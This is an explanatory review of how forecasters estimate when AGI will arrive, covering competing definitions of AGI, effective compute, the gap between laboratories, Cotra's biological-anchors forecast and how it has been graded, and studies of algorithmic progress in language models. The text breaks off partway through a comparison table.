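# Forecasting the arrival of AGI from algorithmic progress, the gap between laboratories and what laboratories say

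## What is forecast, and from which measurements

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most cognitive work at least as well as people. Forecasts of its arrival draw on measurements of how fast AI models improve, the gap between the leading laboratory and those behind it, and what the laboratories report about their own work. The predicted dates range from the next year or two to the twenty-second century. A good part of that range comes from forecasters predicting different events rather than disagreeing about AI.

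### One word, many tests

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the RAND Corporation, lists eight definitions of AGI. OpenAI's charter defines it as systems that can do most economically valuable work. Others define it as an AI that can carry out all of AI research, or one that changes the economy as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

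Forecasting a date for AGI requires a test for whether it has arrived. The largest survey of AI researchers, held in October 2023 and reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025), used two tests. The Forecasting Research Institute, which polls a standing panel of AI experts and skilled forecasters, wrote its own for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The forecasting website Metaculus has two questions about AGI. The easier is *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, which now uses the term "weakly general AI", and the harder is *When will the first general AI system be devised*. The AI Futures Project, a small group that models AI progress, mostly avoids the word AGI and forecasts dates for narrower milestones inside an AI company.

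| Test | What the AI must do | Physical work? | Further conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues: high-level machine intelligence | Every task, better and more cheaply than human workers | Yes | Feasibility is enough, without adoption |
| Grace and colleagues: full automation of labour | Every occupation, better and more cheaply than human workers | Yes | Feasibility is enough, without adoption |
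| Forecasting Research Institute: AGI | Beat the 90th-percentile professional on 90% of useful non-physical tasks, in every mainly non-physical occupation | No | On sale, at no more than five times the cost of human labour; most panellists agree that it exists |
| Metaculus: weakly general AI | Pass a Turing test; score 90% on Winograd schemas (common-sense puzzles about pronouns); reach the 75th percentile in SAT mathematics; explore the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* within 100 hours of play | No | One unified system |
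| Metaculus: general AI | Pass a harder, adversarial Turing test; build a model Ferrari from the instructions; average 90% on a broad question set; solve 90% of interview-level coding problems at the first attempt | Yes, the model car | One unified system |
| AI Futures Project: automated coder | Do a leading AI company's coding | No | The company would sooner lose its human software engineers than its coding AI |
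| AI Futures Project: superhuman AI researcher | Do AI research | No | The company would sooner rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team without AI |

The first two rows look almost alike, yet the researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047 and a 50% chance of full automation of labour only by 2116. The gap is strange because an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so a machine that does every task should be able to do every job. Grace and colleagues say they do not know what accounts for it, but they note that only the first question told people to assume that science continues without major disruption, and that the second followed questions about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver. Forecasts for a single test can also differ with how the question is asked. Researchers who named the year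 in which the chance would reach 50% put high-level machine intelligence 17 years away, while the answers of those who gave probabilities for fixed years implied 34.

In October 2026, the median forecasts on Metaculus were September 2027 for the weakly general system and November 2030 for the general one. OpenAI's GPT-4 could already handle parts of the weaker test in 2023. It could solve Winograd schemas and beat most high-school students at college entrance exams, according to *Will we have AGI by 2030*, a guide from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. To pass the test, a single system must complete all four parts, one of which is a video game.

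People can also omit or misstate a forecast's test when they repeat its date, and a date such as 2047 or 2050 means little without the test. Sarma and colleagues, whose text was largely drafted by language models, state the survey's test correctly in their summary, but a later passage attaches the survey's results to an older and far easier definition, AI that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". The Forecasting Research Institute's article has a smaller inconsistency, since the main text sets the bar at the 90th-percentile professional and a footnote sets it at the top human performance.

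"Arrival" is also ambiguous. Sarma and colleagues distinguish when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, from when it is widely used and when it measurably affects society. American factories began to electrify two to four decades before productivity rose across the sector. Software may spread faster, since ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months. Still, a computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no large effect on jobs before 2045 could both be right. The AI Futures Project's milestones concern the first stage. An AI company could replace its programmers while no machine can wire a house, which is one of the tasks in Grace and colleagues' survey.

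### The quantities people measure

Training compute is the number of calculations that go into training a model. According to 80,000 Hours, the training compute of the largest models grows roughly fourfold each year.

Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that lets a model reach the same performance with less training compute. A laboratory that needs a third of the compute it needed a year ago for the same score has made threefold progress. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since some base year. With compute growing fourfold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, 80,000 Hours calculates that effective compute grows twelvefold a year. Effective compute is useful because it combines hardware and methods in a single measure. Its weakness is that it assumes a threefold gain in efficiency is worth the same as three times the compute,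 however large the training run.

Catch-up progress is the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a capability that some model already has. A well-known example is V3, a model from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, which came out about two years after GPT-4 and was about ten times more efficient. 80,000 Hours calls this roughly on trend, though investors took it for a revolution and Western technology shares fell. Followers may catch up at a different speed from the leader's own progress, because they know the capability can be reached and often know roughly how.

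The distance between two laboratories can be measured as a lag or as a capability gap. Lag is the time a follower takes to reach a score the leader already had. OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length, in autumn 2024, and DeepSeek replicated many of its results in January 2025, a lag of three or four months. The capability gap is the difference between two models' scores on the same day, say 150 points against 145. It is about equal to the lag times the leader's rate of improvement. If the leader gains ten points a year, a follower half a year behind trails by five points. If the leader speeds up to twenty points a year, the same lag produces a gap of ten points, and people looking at scores will say the leader is pulling away although the lag has not changed.

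Labour uplift is the amount of work staff do with AI divided by the amount they would do without it in the same time, so a team that finishes in one week what would have taken it two has an uplift of two. Acceleration of progress is the present rate of capability improvement divided by an earlier rate, so a laboratory whose models used to gain ten points a year and now gain fifteen has an acceleration of 1.5. The two figures can differ widely because research also needs chips to run experiments on, and engineers who write code twice as fast may spend the time they save waiting for results.

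Forecasts commonly use two measures of a model's capability, the time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index. The time horizon is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled human would take. The Epoch Capabilities Index is a single score that the research institute Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. Forecasters often express growth in a measure as a doubling time, the time it takes to double.

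### From a measurement to a date

Nearly every forecast built on such measurements has the same skeleton. It takes a present level, a rate of improvement and a threshold at which the chosen test counts as passed, and divides:

years left = (threshold − level) / rate

Most of the quantities grow by multiplication, so forecasters subtract their logarithms, counting in doublings or factors of ten. The formula also assumes a constant rate, so a forecaster who expects the rate to change must instead add up each future year's gain until the total covers the distance.

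Here is an invented example. At the start of 2027 the best known model has a certain amount of effective compute, a forecaster judges that AGI needs 1,000 times as much, and effective compute grows tenfold a year. The distance is three factors of ten, the rate is one a year, and AGI arrives at the start of 2030. Now let one term at a time be wrong:

| Term | True state of affairs | AGI arrives |
|---|---|---|
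| Level | An unreleased model already has ten times the effective compute of the best known one | Start of 2029 |
| Rate | Growth is fivefold a year | Spring 2031 |
| Threshold | AGI needs 100,000 times as much | Start of 2032 |
| Correction | After the first year, growth slows to half a factor of ten a year | Start of 2032 |
| Correction | After the first year, growth speeds up to two factors of ten a year | Start of 2029 |

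An error of one factor of ten in the level or the threshold shifts the forecast by a year in this example, however far off AGI is. An error in the rate matters more the further off AGI is. The same error that shifts the forecast by about fifteen months over three factors of ten shifts it by more than four years over ten. The threshold is usually the least certain of the three, because it describes a model that does not exist, while the level and rate come from existing models.

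Informed people disagree most about the correction, because there are good reasons for making it either positive or negative. 80,000 Hours argues in a guide that spending on chips and the research workforce cannot keep growing at present rates much beyond 2030, which would slow progress. It also says that AI that helps with AI research could fit three to five years of progress into less than one.

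Grace and colleagues use a simple version of the formula. They asked researchers what fraction of the way to human level their own area had come since they entered it. If a researcher has worked in an area for ten years and thinks it has come a third of the way in that time, the formula gives twenty more years. The median projection was 19 years, close to the 24 years the survey got by asking directly about high-level machine intelligence. The calculation did not correct for changes in the rate of progress, but 60% of respondents said progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the area and only 17% said the first half, so by their account 19 years was probably too long.

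Sarma and colleagues cite a scale, built by Dan Hendrycks and others on a psychological theory of human intelligence, on which GPT-4 scores 27% and GPT-5 scores 57%. Those models came out in March 2023 and August 2025, so the score rose by a little over 12 points a year. At that rate, the remaining 43 points would take about three and a half years, until early 2029. But two scores can't show whether the rate is changing. The remaining points also differ from those already gained, since the scale shows critical deficits in basic abilities such as long-term memory.

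A forecast can be made without a level or a rate. Tom Davidson made one in 2021, and Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) explains how. In the simplest version, each year since the Dartmouth conference of 1956, the founding event of AI research, counts as one failed attempt to build AGI. Laplace's rule of succession adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, so after 65 failures the chance of success in the next year is 1 in 67, or about 1.5%. Davidson replaced those starting odds with ones based on the history of other ambitious technologies and reached a central estimate of 8% for AGI by 2036. His estimate was 4% if an attempt meant a calendar year and 15% if it meant a 1% rise in the largest training compute. The method suits somebody who believes that measurements of progress carry no information about how far away AGI is. For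 anyone else, it ignores how close present systems have come, which is the best evidence available.

### What the gap between laboratories adds

A forecast of when the first AGI will arrive covers only the leading laboratory. Adding the lag between laboratories gives dates for the others. If the leader passes the test in January 2030 and the nearest follower is nine months behind, the follower passes it in October. The lag can also be used to estimate how long one company or country would have AGI to itself. Both uses assume that a lag measured on past scores will hold, which is doubtful if the leader stops publishing, stops releasing its best models, or starts to progress faster by using AI that the followers don't have.

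The gap between laboratories also suggests where progress comes from. Sarma and colleagues report that xAI, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a major new model between 17 November and 11 December 2025, and that each briefly held top positions on benchmarks before the next one took over. The four companies probably reached similar performance within 25 days because they drew on inputs that all of them share, such as similar chips, published research and staff who change employers, rather than on one laboratory's secrets. A trend based on shared inputs is safer to extrapolate because it would continue if any single company failed.

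This inference can go wrong in two ways. First, release dates are partly a commercial choice, and a company can hold back a stronger model and release one just good enough to compete with a rival's. Second, a follower may stay close by copying, for instance by training on the answers of the leader's model. The gap is then small even though progress depends on the leader, and if the leader stopped, the follower would soon stop too.

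### Why laboratories' statements count as evidence

The strongest models are often not on the market. A laboratory may finish training a model in January and release it in June. In between, outsiders cannot test it, so their estimate of the present level is too low. They can at least test open-weight models directly, since anyone can download the trained parameters. Sarma and colleagues note that the key inputs are also often proprietary or hard to verify. They consider the speed-up of AI research by AI the most relevant leading indicator of rapid gains. They think laboratories are best placed to track it, and that outsiders' guesses from indirect signals are far less reliable.

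So the correction term, which is the most open to dispute, depends heavily on statements from companies that sell AI and raise money on its prospects. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025, some at laboratories such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and some at universities. The academics were more sceptical that AI research by AI would lead to explosive growth. Perhaps the laboratory staff had seen something the academics had not. People who expect explosive growth may also choose to work at such laboratories, or come to expect it once they are there. Interviews are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

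## Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast and its estimate of algorithmic progress

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a senior research analyst at the foundation Open Philanthropy, estimated the level, the rate and the threshold in a draft report on transformative AI (TAI), *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020). In an interview, *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Filan, 2021), she described TAI as AI that makes the economy grow about ten times faster. According to *Biological Anchors*, a summary on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, she put the chance of it arriving at 10% by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

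It is too early to judge those dates. But Cotra also projected how fast spending would grow, chip prices would fall and algorithms would improve each year, and there are now six years of data to compare with her projections.

### From the brain to a date

Cotra began by asking how much compute it would take to train a transformative model with the methods of 2020. Since no such model existed, she used quantities from biology as stand-ins and called them anchors. Her main anchors start from the human brain, which she estimated does about 10¹⁵ FLOP (single arithmetic operations) per second. She allowed the model ten times that, because the designs of 2020 seemed cruder than the brain. From the usual ratio between a neural network's computation and its size, she gave it about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters. The compute needed for training is then

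training compute = F × H × N

where F is the computation per second of the model's thinking and N is the number of training examples, which rises with the number of parameters. H is the "effective horizon length", roughly how many seconds of thinking it takes to find out whether the model is doing well. With F at 10¹⁶, 22 trillion examples and a horizon of 32 seconds, the product is about 7 × 10³⁰ FLOP.

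The compute needed to train a model rises in proportion to the horizon length, which is how long it takes to get feedback on the model's output. That is about a second for predicting the next word, but might be years for running a research programme. Cotra called the horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty. She considered everything from one second to several years plausible, and her median estimate of the compute required ranged from about 10³¹ FLOP for the shortest horizons to about 10³⁸ FLOP for the longest.

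She then assumed that better algorithms would shrink each requirement at a steady pace until they reached a limit:

| Anchor | Basis of the requirement | Median need in 2020, FLOP | Halving time | Largest possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computation in a human brain while it grows up | 10²⁸ | 3.5 years | 100-fold |
| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback within seconds or minutes | 10³¹ | 3 years | 100-fold |
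| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ | 3 years | 1,000-fold |
| Medium horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback within hours or days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 2 years | 1,000-fold |
| Long horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback after months or years | 10³⁸ | 2 years | 10,000-fold |
| Evolution | Computation in all animal brains over evolutionary history | 10⁴¹ | 2 years | 100,000-fold |

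Cotra spread 90% of her confidence over these six anchors and kept 10% for the possibility that all of them were too low.

Cotra projected that the computation a dollar buys would double about every two and a half years. Spending on the largest training run would grow quickly and then level off near 1% of American GDP, which Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* puts at $233 billion for 2021. For each anchor, transformative AI becomes affordable in the year when the compute a developer can buy exceeds the falling amount needed to train it. Her forecast is the weighted average over the anchors.

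### The source of the algorithmic estimate

Cotra wrote that she had done very little research on algorithmic progress and had spent less time on it than on any other main part of the model. Her main source was one paper on image recognition.

In that paper, *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020), two OpenAI researchers measured how the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance fell over time. They used the score of AlexNet, the 2012 network that set off the boom in deep learning. When allowed five guesses per picture, AlexNet named the right object 79.1% of the time. They retrained later networks, mostly from public code, and counted the arithmetic operations each one needed to match that score. GoogLeNet needed 4.3 times less compute than AlexNet. EfficientNet, from 2019, needed 44 times less, because it made 22 times fewer passes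 through the data and each pass took half as much compute. The 44-fold gain over seven years means that the compute needed halved about every 16 months.

The figure depends somewhat on how the networks were trained. AlexNet was within half a percent of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data, and Hernandez and Brown calculated that the gain would have been 30-fold if training had stopped there. That would lengthen the halving time only to about 17 months. The choice of image recognition matters more. Hernandez and Brown found faster gains in Go, the video game *Dota* and machine translation, and they said it was unclear how far the trend would apply to other tasks.

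Cotra also had a second-hand summary of a 2013 survey by Katja Grace, which suggested halving times of 13 to 36 months in six areas of computing. She lengthened these figures to a range of two to three and a half years. She reasoned that researchers can tune their methods directly to a narrow benchmark but cannot tune for a transformative model before one exists. She also thought such a model might need separate advances in vision, language and movement. Both arguments are reasonable, but she could have drawn the opposite conclusion from the faster gains Hernandez and Brown had found outside image recognition.

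A halving time of 16 months means that algorithms become about 1.7 times as efficient each year, compared with 1.2 to 1.4 times under Cotra's halving times.

### Projected and observed growth

Alexander graded the forecast in 2026 in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, published on Astral Codex Ten. He used John Crox's 2025 report card on a successor to Cotra's model, with observed figures from Epoch AI. In the table, the expected growth in compute is calculated from the other two expected figures.

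| Yearly growth | Expected | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for the largest training runs | about 2.8-fold | 3.6-fold |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.3-fold | 3.0-fold |
| Effective compute | 3.6-fold | 10.7-fold |

Cotra's forecasts of spending and the price of computation were close, according to Astral Codex Ten. She didn't account for companies training their models for longer, which probably explains much of her smaller error, on compute. Her larger error was on algorithms, and it accounts for about three quarters of the error in the growth of effective compute, measured on a logarithmic scale. The threefold figure is itself an estimate, though, and efficiency is harder to measure than chips or spending.

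Using Cotra's anchors, Alexander estimates that AGI is about twelve orders of magnitude (factors of ten) beyond the models of 2020. At 3.6-fold growth a year, closing that gap takes until about 2042. Correcting only the algorithmic figure moves the date to 2033, and correcting compute as well moves it to about 2032. If Cotra had used Hernandez and Brown's 16-month halving time unchanged, her date would have been less than four years earlier. So most of the algorithmic error was already in the evidence she relied on. Alexander's explanation is that researchers had already found most of the easy savings for a task as simple as AlexNet's, while there was still much to gain at the frontier.

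Cotra's own median is ten years later than 2042, at least partly because she expected growth to slow. Spending would approach its ceiling, and algorithms would then have to supply more of the progress. An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose AGI needs a million times today's effective compute, which is six orders of magnitude:

| Yearly algorithmic gain | Years needed if compute grows fivefold a year | Years needed if compute stays flat |
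|---|---|---|
| 1.3-fold | 7.4 | 53 |
| 3-fold | 5.1 | 12.6 |
| 6-fold | 4.1 | 7.7 |

A forecaster who assumes that algorithms improve by a factor of 1.3 a year when the true factor is 3 will be wrong by a little over two years if compute keeps growing, and by forty years if it doesn't. Underestimating algorithmic progress therefore causes the largest errors in forecasts where compute growth slows, as it does in Cotra's.

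Astral Codex Ten credits two critics with spotting the weakness. The pseudonymous blogger Nostalgebraist pointed out that the algorithmic forecast rested on one paper about image classifiers. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, objected that Cotra had used single values rather than ranges for quantities such as algorithmic efficiency. A range that included threefold growth would have given early dates more probability. Cotra gave less than 10% probability to dates as early as the median forecast of 2026.

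### Whether the anchor was the weaker part

Other critics objected to the anchors themselves. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of AI, did not believe that one can infer how much computation a machine needs from how much the brain uses. He also expected a new kind of method that no steady rate of algorithmic progress could represent, much as no amount of money would have bought a working aeroplane in 1900. Alexander replies that no such method had appeared by 2026 and that progress had stayed smooth and measurable.

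A commenter on Cotra's *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* raised a more technical objection. In 2022, research on the Chinchilla language model showed that developers had been making their models too large and training them on too little data. A brain cannot easily get more data, because that would require a longer life, so evolution may have made it larger than a machine with the same abilities needs to be. Another commenter replied that total computation is what matters, and that a larger network learns faster from the same data.

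Alexander defends the anchors by arguing that the extreme ones cancel out, so the forecast barely changes if only the brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days remains. This is a good answer to complaints about the stranger anchors, such as evolution, but the middle one could still be wrong. The choice of anchor also matters a great deal. Epoch AI's *Projecting compute trends* compared all six anchors with one projection of compute, assuming no algorithmic progress, and found that the largest training run would pass the lowest anchor in about 2030, the median one in about 2046 and the highest in about 2072.

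The two errors also interact. Cotra's short and long horizons are seven orders of magnitude apart, a gap that would take about thirteen years to cover at the growth she expected and about seven at the observed growth. By underestimating algorithmic progress, she made her uncertainty about the anchor look more important than it was.

In August 2022 Cotra moved her median from 2050 to 2040, mostly by revising what AI would have to be able to do, as Stein-Perlman (2022) noted in *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040*. She had earlier pictured a system that could do almost any remote job, but now thought that AI able to automate most AI research would be enough. This easier test also made short horizons more plausible. She found that she had underestimated how much computation a dollar bought in 2020 by a factor of almost ten, and she now expected success with AI to attract more investment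 and speed up research. She did not simply raise her estimate of the rate of algorithmic progress. A commenter who had heard that newer data suggested efficiency doubled every year asked whether she still assumed a doubling time of two and a half years.

A reader of Astral Codex Ten took this revision as a sign that the opinions of people around Cotra had shaped her result. The reader argued that if her 2020 figure for algorithmic progress had been higher, she would have adjusted something else until the date looked respectable again. Alexander answered that she had little freedom, because only one suitable study of algorithmic progress existed. The reader replied that her changes in 2022 showed how many other inputs she could have moved. The reader is right that she could have adjusted the result, but there is no direct evidence that she did.

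Tom Davidson's successor to the model, introduced in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, lets AI speed up the research that improves AI. Its central date for full automation of the economy was about 2040. Alexander says that Epoch AI's growth figures move the model's date to 2030. But *Takeoff speeds update*, which appears to be the report card he used, changed more than the growth rates. It also cut the compute needed for full automation from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP, based on a guess that the AI of late 2024 could do about 2.5% of AI research tasks.

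| Change to Davidson's model | Full automation |
|---|---|
| None | About 2040 |
| Faster growth only | Late 2034 |
| Lower requirement only | 2032 |
| Both | Late 2028 |

In Davidson's model, faster growth explains between 30% and half of the shift, depending on which change is applied first. The change in threshold matters at least as much, and the new threshold is based on a guess about how much work existing AI can do.

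Epoch AI's 2023 model based its compute requirement on language models instead of the brain. It estimated how much compute a language model would need before a human judge could no longer reliably tell its scientific writing from a human expert's, by extrapolating from the known relation between compute and prediction error. For algorithmic progress, it started from a later estimate for image recognition of about 2.5-fold a year. Its median date for transformative AI was 2029, with a 57% chance by 2030, though Epoch AI warned that this was not its researchers' overall view. The model also gave a 10% chance that transformative AI would come after 2084 or never. This is because effective compute could still fall short of the requirement when spending nears its limit and algorithmic gains run out, and it would grow very slowly after that.

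## Estimates of algorithmic progress in language models

Astral Codex Ten graded Cotra's forecast against a threefold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency, which is also the best-known estimate for language models. Later estimates run as high as 60-fold. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, gives a range of 3 to 60. Compounded over five years, a threefold yearly gain lets a developer match an old model with 1/243 of its compute, and a 60-fold gain with about one 780-millionth. Much of the disagreement comes from researchers using the same name for different measurements.

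### A regression on 231 models

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) starts from a scaling law, a formula for how a model's errors shrink as the model and its training data grow:

loss = E + A / Nᵅ + B / Dᵝ

Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. N is the number of parameters and D the amount of training text. E is the loss that no model can avoid, because text is never fully predictable. The other letters are constants. The researchers then let both N and D grow with time:

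effective N = N × exp(g × t)

effective D = D × exp(h × t)

Here t is the number of years since a base year, and g and h are the yearly rates of improvement. The formula treats a later model as if it had more parameters and more training data than it actually has. Training compute is proportional to N times D, so the compute needed for a fixed loss falls by a factor of exp(g + h) each year.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that a fit to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a 2.7-fold gain in efficiency per year, usually rounded to three, with an interval of 1.8 to 6.3. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives almost the same range, two- to sixfold per year, citing a 2024 study.

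In this regression, algorithmic quality depends only on the date, which amounts to assuming that every laboratory has equally good methods at any given time. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter survey of the field, one of the researchers admits that this assumption is clearly false. Parker Whitfill has argued that it could make the estimate much too high or too low, with true growth perhaps nine times slower. Updated data also widen the confidence interval, which then runs from 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year.

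Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) dropped this assumption in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* They modelled the scores of 809 models from October 2022 to March 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, using each model's compute, release period and developer. Efficiency varied widely between developers. DeepSeek used compute 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers did, and Microsoft 60 times as efficiently. Even within one company, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency got 41 times as much from their compute as models at the 10th. The progress shared by all developers was 7.5-fold between the first and last periods, whose midpoints are about 20 months apart, or roughly 3.5-fold a year. So Whitfill is right about the assumption, but dropping it still gives an estimate close to threefold a year, at least for these years and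 this test.

### Gains that grow with compute

The 2024 estimate compounds to a 22,000-fold gain over about a decade. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find the inventions responsible. Nearly all current language models are Transformers, a 2017 design that replaced an older one, the LSTM. In an ablation experiment, the researchers trained a small Transformer of 3.6 million parameters, undid one later improvement at a time, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss.

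Most improvements were small. A newer way of encoding the position of words raised efficiency by 44%, and a better activation function raised it by 17%. One step in the network keeps signals at a steady size. Moving that step earlier raised efficiency by 87%, and simplifying it added 9%. The modern optimiser, the rule for adjusting parameters during training, was 1.67 times as efficient as the old one. Different learning rate schedules made almost no difference.

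The separate gains, including the step from LSTM to Transformer, multiply to a predicted 21.7-fold improvement, but Gundlach and colleagues measured 7.9-fold. They explain that an ablation can overstate a component's value because the older part put in its place may not fit the rest of a modern model. For changes they could not test well, they took estimates from other work: about 2-fold for mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each word, 3-fold for better data and 1.6-fold for better ways of cutting text into pieces. Combined with the measured gain, these give a total of about 76-fold, which leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

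They found a likely explanation by training both designs at a range of sizes. Loss above the unavoidable minimum scaled as compute to the power −0.067 for LSTMs and −0.093 for Transformers. At equal loss, the Transformer's compute advantage therefore more than doubles with each tenfold increase in its compute. The advantage was 7.9-fold at the loss used in the ablations and 29-fold at the lowest loss they compared, and their curves imply 77-fold at 2017 compute levels. An early Transformer and a modern one had nearly the same exponent, so the later tweaks help a large model about as much as a small one.

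Another gain also grows with compute. It came from correcting a widely used scaling law of 2020, by Kaplan and others, which had favoured the oversized models that the Chinchilla research found wasteful. The mistake costs more in a larger training run. At the compute of a notable model in 2023, about 10²² FLOP, the gains are as follows:

| Change | Gain in efficiency | Share of total, in logarithms |
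|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early Transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| Kaplan to Chinchilla scaling | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| Everything else, chiefly small tweaks and mixture of experts | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| All together | about 3,360-fold | 100% |

This total is within a factor of 6.5 of 22,000, and better data may account for some of the rest. But the LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, according to Epoch AI's newsletter, so the 352-fold figure comes from extrapolating a curve across five orders of magnitude. If the difference between the two exponents were 25% smaller or larger, with the fit held fixed at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total could range from 485-fold to almost 36,000-fold. Few people have studied how best to scale up an LSTM, and better settings might narrow its gap with the Transformer. The small-scale measurements are solid, and a study of speech models also found that Transformers scale more steeply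 than LSTMs, but the total at 2023 scale is little more than a plausible reconstruction.

If the reconstruction is right, developers with small budgets have benefited little from the progress. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the gain over the period might be only 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain expected from Moore's law over ten years.

### One capability number from many benchmarks

The regression and the ablations both use loss, which says little about what a model can do. Benchmarks are closer to that, but they wear out. Soon the best models all score near 100%, while on a harder replacement the older models all score near zero, so no single test can compare models several years apart. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got round this by placing models and benchmarks on one scale. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the same method with rescaled numbers. Its formula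 is

score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

where σ is an S-shaped curve from 0% to 100%. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. With a slope of 1, a model one unit above the difficulty scores 73% and a model one unit below it scores 27%.

The researchers estimated capability, difficulty and slope by computer, finding the values that best reproduce 1,324 known scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Models scored on several benchmarks make it possible to put the benchmarks on one scale. Suppose model A scores 90% on an old test and 10% on a new one, and model B scores 50% on the new one. If both tests have a slope of 1, A's capability is 2.2 units above the old test's difficulty and 2.2 below the new test's. B's capability equals the new test's difficulty, so it is 4.4 units above the old test's difficulty, even if B never took the old test. The zero point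 and unit size are arbitrary, so the researchers gave WinoGrande, a common-sense test, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65, and the capability of the best available model rose by about 0.55 units a year.

To find out how much of that gain came from algorithms, they assumed that

capability = k × ln(compute) + b

The parameter k measures how much capability a model gains from extra compute alone. Estimates of k from families of Meta's Llama models, which differ in size but share a training recipe, average 0.168. Algorithmic quality, b, is the part of capability that compute does not explain, and it rose by 0.297 units a year among leading models. To gain as much from compute alone, a developer would have to multiply compute by exp(0.297 / 0.168), or about 6. Algorithmic progress therefore cut the compute needed for a given capability about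 sixfold a year.

The estimate depends heavily on k:

| Family used to estimate k | k | Yearly rise in b | Yearly fall in compute needed (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5-fold (2 to 10) |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4-fold (1 to 10) |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20-fold (7 to 50) |

A lower k raises the estimate because it attributes less of the improvement to compute, which leaves more for algorithms, and because it makes each unit of capability equivalent to more compute. Each family has only four models, and the researchers do not know why Llama 3.1 differs from the others. When they estimated k from all models with known compute, which biases k upwards, the result was 2.7-fold a year. An ordinary regression on compute and date gave 20-fold. The same team therefore got estimates that differ by a factor of seven from the same set of capability scores. Sixfold is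 a reasonable middle value, but the data can't exclude threefold.

### The compute needed to catch up

The highest estimate comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on catastrophic risks from AI. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher, covers only catch-up progress, in models from 2023 to 2025.

Frontier progress is harder to measure than catch-up progress, which can be measured from release dates, scores and compute alone. To know how much frontier methods improved between 2023 and 2025, one would have to know what a developer could have achieved in 2023 with the compute of 2025. Ho, Denain and colleagues need k because that result cannot be observed.

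Scher took scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, and compute estimates from Epoch AI. For each of a series of score levels, he selected the models that had reached it with less compute than any earlier model and fitted a line through them. The compute needed to reach a given level fell by a median of 16-fold a year. An average using weights he chose himself gave 57-fold, which he rounds to 60. Estimates for individual levels ranged from twofold to 30,000-fold a year.

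The steepest line shows how fragile the method is. It starts with xAI's Grok 3, which used an enormous amount of compute. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached the same level with far less. The difference does not reflect a tenfold improvement invented in that week. Errors in compute estimates can also distort a line, because the method selects the lowest figure and is likely to pick one that is too low.

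A commenter on the post argued that the result was driven by Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B, which both relied heavily on brute compute. Scher reran the analysis without them and got an average of 44-fold and an unchanged median of 16-fold, and the commenter withdrew the claim. The two also made similar forecasts of how much less compute would be needed after a year to match a DeepSeek model of September 2025. Scher said 20-fold and the commenter said about 13-fold. Scher's overall estimate of catch-up progress is also 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200. This estimate is more believable than the 60 in his title because it does not depend on the weights.

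### Why the figures differ

| Study | What falls | Models | Yearly factor | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Pre-training compute for a fixed loss | 2012–2023 | 2.7 | 1.8–6.3 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Compute for a fixed loss, from known inventions, at the scale of notable models | 2012–2023 | 2.1 | 1.8–2.6 if the exponent gap is 25% off |
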